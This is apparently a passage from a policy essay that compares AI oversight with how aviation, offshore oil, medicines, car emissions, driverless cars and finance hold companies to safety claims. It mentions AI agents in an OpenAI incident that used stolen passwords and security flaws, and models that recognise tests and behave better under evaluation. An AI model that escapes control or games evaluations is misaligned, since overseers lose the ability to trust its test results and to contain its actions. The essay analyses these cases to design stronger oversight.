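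An AI regulator could charge each developer a levy, assign assessors by lot and have a second team rerun a sample of their tests. This would be harder than it was in Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors and where the tests measured smoke, which is easier to measure twice than a model's hidden intentions. Few groups can assess AI models, and OpenAI's pilot alone occupies four of them, so a regulator that drew lots today might well pick an assessor that already works with the company.

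## How other industries hold companies to their safety claims

AI developers still largely decide for themselves what to record, how to argue that a model is safe, and which outsiders to give access to. Companies in older industries have lost much of this freedom, usually after a disaster or a fraud.

| Industry | What companies must record or argue | Who checks | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
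| Aviation (US) | Flight data, cockpit sound and work on the aircraft | A regulator, and a separate investigator after accidents | Fines, grounding, limits on production |
| Offshore oil (UK) | A safety case for each installation | The Health and Safety Executive | A ban on operating |
| Medicines (US) | Complete test data, with a log of every change | Government inspectors | Import bans, prosecution |
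| Cars (US) | Emissions tests and reports of driverless crashes | Federal and state regulators | Fines, loss of approvals or permits |
| Finance (US) | Accounts that top executives have signed | Auditors, whom a public board inspects | Fines, prison |

### Aviation

US airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversations, radio messages and background noise, from which investigators can work out things like engine speed.

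The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces aviation safety rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and recommend improvements. The NTSB can investigate without being invited and can demand records, but it can't fine anyone or order a change. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

Separating the accident investigator from the regulator helps when the regulator is partly to blame, because a regulator would find it harder to report its own failures. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Workers had opened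 the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedure called for a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the panel was back in place, but nobody created the record. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the panel. Boeing had had problems complying with this procedure for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted its ineffective attempts to fix them.

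A factory photograph did show the closed panel without its bolts. Investigators of AI incidents also need evidence that the team under investigation doesn't control, such as network logs or the victim's own records.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month, and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also recommends that the FAA keep its audit findings for more than five years so that inspectors can spot recurring problems.

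Investigators have lost recordings of what pilots said during emergencies because cockpit voice recorders kept only the last two hours and recorded over the rest. The NTSB counted 14 such losses between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more investigations had been hampered by them by January 2024. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires recorders in newly built aircraft to keep 25 hours of sound. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The final rule still came more than seven years after the NTSB's recommendation, and Congress had to set a deadline along the way.

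AI developers can copy the reasoning behind the 25 hours, which is that a log has to last longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed. A log that kept only the last week would have lost the beginning of OpenAI's July incident.

Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that never become accidents. As FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains, pilots, mechanics and anyone else can report a safety problem to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and returns the slip that identifies the sender. The FAA may not use the report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who broke the rule by accident, reported it to NASA within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.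 (The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.)

AI workers have nothing quite like aviation's reporting system. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, but that office is also suing OpenAI. An engineer who left a sandbox open by mistake would probably rather tell someone who can't prosecute. Anonymity would be harder to arrange than in aviation because only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of the incident might identify the team. The number of reports also wouldn't measure how often things go wrong. FAA's *Business Rules* notes that less than 20% of aviation reports enter the public database.

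Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a co-author estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a passenger flight fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, radar, collision warnings and pilot training all improved in the same period, so nobody can say how much of this 39-fold improvement came from recorders and investigations. Their contribution was probably not small, since investigators' findings prompted many of the other changes.

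### Offshore oil and the Nimrod

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. As with the Boeing panel, the people who needed to know that a part was missing had no record in front of them.

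The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It required operators to write a safety case for each installation, showing that they had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

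HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 HSE had issued 13 notices about problems that companies had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In response, companies fitted new equipment and improved fire protection on escape routes. By contrast, OpenAI's safety cases go to its own managers, who can stop a training run but work for the company that wants to carry it out.

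The same evaluation contains some of the few numbers on whether safety cases reduce risk. Across 13 installations, the forecast number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE took these forecasts from the companies' own safety cases, and they assume that the companies would finish the planned repairs. HSE also warned that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Of the 21 companies in its management survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. The regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

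Better evidence has been slow to arrive. *Safety Cases* (2020), by researchers at the University of York, still asks how and in what circumstances safety cases serve their purpose.

The Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. One caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger created by design decisions from 1969 onwards. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had worked from 2001 to 2005 on a safety case that should have caught this danger but did not.

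Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found failures by everyone involved in the safety case. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that probably caused the fire, but gave its customer, the ministry, the impression that the work was complete (Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The ministry's team later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

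Part of the reason was that they all assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, although its fatal flaw had been there for decades. AI assessors face the same temptation. METR, for example, took some comfort from Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but not whether the argument was good. Consultants wrote documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and almost nobody at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. The equivalent at an AI company would be a training run whose on-call engineers had never read its safety case.

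Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable if people used them properly. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with the crews and mechanics, and renamed "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and created an independent authority for military airworthiness (Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*). The ministry kept the name "safety case", but *MASSC*, the manual from what is now the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), has a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

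### Medicines

US drug factories must keep the complete data from their laboratory tests, including failed tests. If they keep the data electronically, a 1997 regulation called Part 11 requires the software to keep an audit trail that records who created, changed or deleted an entry, and when, without hiding the earlier version. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may read and copy all of these records. If a company delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated and bans their sale.

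The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes. Section three described an AI company that ran five batches of attempts and published the best one. In a drug laboratory, an inspector could catch this by comparing the instrument's list of runs with the runs in the report. An AI assessor could do the same with the harness's list, if she got it directly from the system rather than from the people who wrote the report.

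Factories must also keep a reserve sample of each batch, normally twice the amount needed for the required tests, until at least a year after the drug expires. If somebody doubts a result, the factory can test the product again. Keeping an old snapshot of a model in usable form would give AI investigators the same option. They lacked it for the research model behind most of the July attack.

Drug companies can still submit false records under Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records. In 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. It admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf. Staff should have tested samples months apart, but they ran some of the tests on the same day or within a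 few days of each other. The results could still have looked plausible in a table. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, had alerted the FDA in 2005. The authorities needed an insider to tell them where to look, and they then took eight years to finish the case.

Some evidence suggests that inspections work better when they are unannounced. FDA inspectors normally arrive unannounced at US factories but have usually given foreign ones notice. A 2025 study by In Joon Noh, John Gray and colleagues compared generic drugs made in India with equivalent drugs made in the United States, and found 54% more reports of severe harm, such as hospitalisation or death, for the Indian ones. Older drugs accounted for most of the difference. Inspection practices are only one possible explanation, since price pressure and long supply chains could also lower quality. The FDA said in May 2025 that it would make more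 unannounced inspections abroad.

Drug inspectors have an easier question to answer than AI assessors do. Two competent chemists using a standard method should agree on how much active ingredient a tablet contains, but two competent people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was deceiving anyone. Complete records would still be a large improvement on a score in a system card, because people who disagreed could argue from the same evidence.

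### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car's exhaust meets legal limits. The manufacturer must also tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about any device that weakens the pollution controls in ordinary driving.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. It used inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully, so anyone who repeated the test would have confirmed Volkswagen's figures. On the road, it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

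Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, funded the work, and the researchers published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next year without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back cars and compensating owners.

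Europe, where Volkswagen had sold most of the cars, added a road test for new models in 2017. Roadside sensors have since measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from slightly older ones. This is some of the better evidence from any of these industries, because the sensors measure emissions in real traffic and the drop coincided with a specific change to the test.

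The researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen, since anyone can hire a car. Outsiders can also buy access to a released AI model and compare how it behaves in obvious tests and in realistic work, if the company's terms allow it. They can't buy access to a model that a company uses only internally. To test one, an assessor would need the company's permission to place test cases among real tasks and compare the transcripts from both.

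### Cruise's crash report

Driverless cars come under a separate reporting rule, which in 2023 required companies to tell the federal road-safety regulator about a serious crash within a day and send an update after ten days. On the night of 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

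Cruise's first report and its ten-day update both left out the dragging, even though staff knew about it by the next morning. Employees tried to play a video of it to several regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging, but connection problems disrupted the playback and nobody pointed the dragging out. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving an assessor 10,000 transcripts without mentioning the one that matters. Companies that are required to keep records should therefore also be required to report the worst of what those records contain.

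Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to a California commission. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. California did far more damage by suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. US developers don't need a permit to release an AI model, so regulators have nothing comparable to suspend.

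It is hard to tell whether the reporting rule prevents crashes, because companies keep changing their software, their fleet sizes and the cities they drive in. But without the rule, Cruise's omission would not have been an offence.

### Finance

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. With each quarterly and annual report, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

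A signature makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove what they knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

An AI company's chief executive could sign its main safety claims in the same way. This would work only for precise claims, because a vague one would be almost impossible to prove false. AI developers also have no agreed rules on what counts as a successful attack, unlike accountants, who have detailed rules for revenue.

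The Act also changed who oversees auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million for other work. As investigators closed in, Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002, its clients left, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so auditors neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

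The inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors concentrate on risky ones. In a study published in 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail. This supports inspecting AI assessors too, although the study measured auditors' behavior rather than investors' losses.

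The Act's overall effect is harder to isolate. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in 2014 and couldn't establish whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs, partly because it applied to nearly all listed companies at once, which left few good comparisons.

Credit rating agencies had official recognition too, but it didn't prevent their failure before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts how banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of mortgages and could go to a more compliant competitor if one hesitated. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. When the government sued another agency, Standard & Poor's, the company argued that its promises of objectivity were puffery. A judge rejected this argument, and Standard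 & Poor's settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to behave like the rating agencies. The agencies' penalties came about ten years late and never threatened their survival, whereas they would have lost customers immediately by turning business away. Andersen is a partial counterexample because its clients did leave, but Scholl thinks governments are now reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail.

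Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reward for inventing better tests, which was supposed to be the advantage of a private market. That would be a significant loss in AI, where good tests are still scarce. A regulator could avoid this by assigning routine audits at random and paying for research on new tests separately.

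### Where AI differs

Safety rules in these industries change slowly. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release every 110 days. At that rate, an AI company would release about 24 models between the NTSB's request for longer voice recordings and the FAA's rule. The Nimrod's safety case took four years, and British oil companies had two and a half years to get their first safety cases accepted. Because a rule that names a particular test may be out of date before it takes effect, rules for AI have to cover things that stay the same between models, such as keeping transcripts or reporting incidents.

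Older industries also know more about how their products fail. Engineers preparing an offshore safety case could use records of past leaks and fires, though some managers still told HSE's researchers that they doubted the resulting numbers. AI developers have no long record of escaped agents to calculate a rate from. But companies can overstate this difference, because ordinary alarms can detect a failure even when its cause is new. OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords and known kinds of security flaw, and staff had seen related behaviour in May and June.

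Unlike a platform under inspection, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's cars are the closest precedent, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could look for the people who ordered it. During training, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer might truthfully deny having built a defeat device. An AI rule modelled on the emissions law should therefore apply whenever behaviour in tests and in real use differs by more than a set amount, whatever the developer intended.

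Even the NTSB, which has only about 400 employees, is short of experts. It solves this by borrowing engineers from the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others involved in an accident, but not lawyers or insurers, while its own staff lead the investigation. The companies have an interest in the result, which a RAND study warned about in 2000, but their interests often conflict, so an airline's engineers have good reason to question what the manufacturer's engineers say. An investigation of an incident like the July attack could combine staff from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the companies whose servers the agents used. Somebody independent would still have to lead it, with the power to demand records that OpenAI would rather not share.
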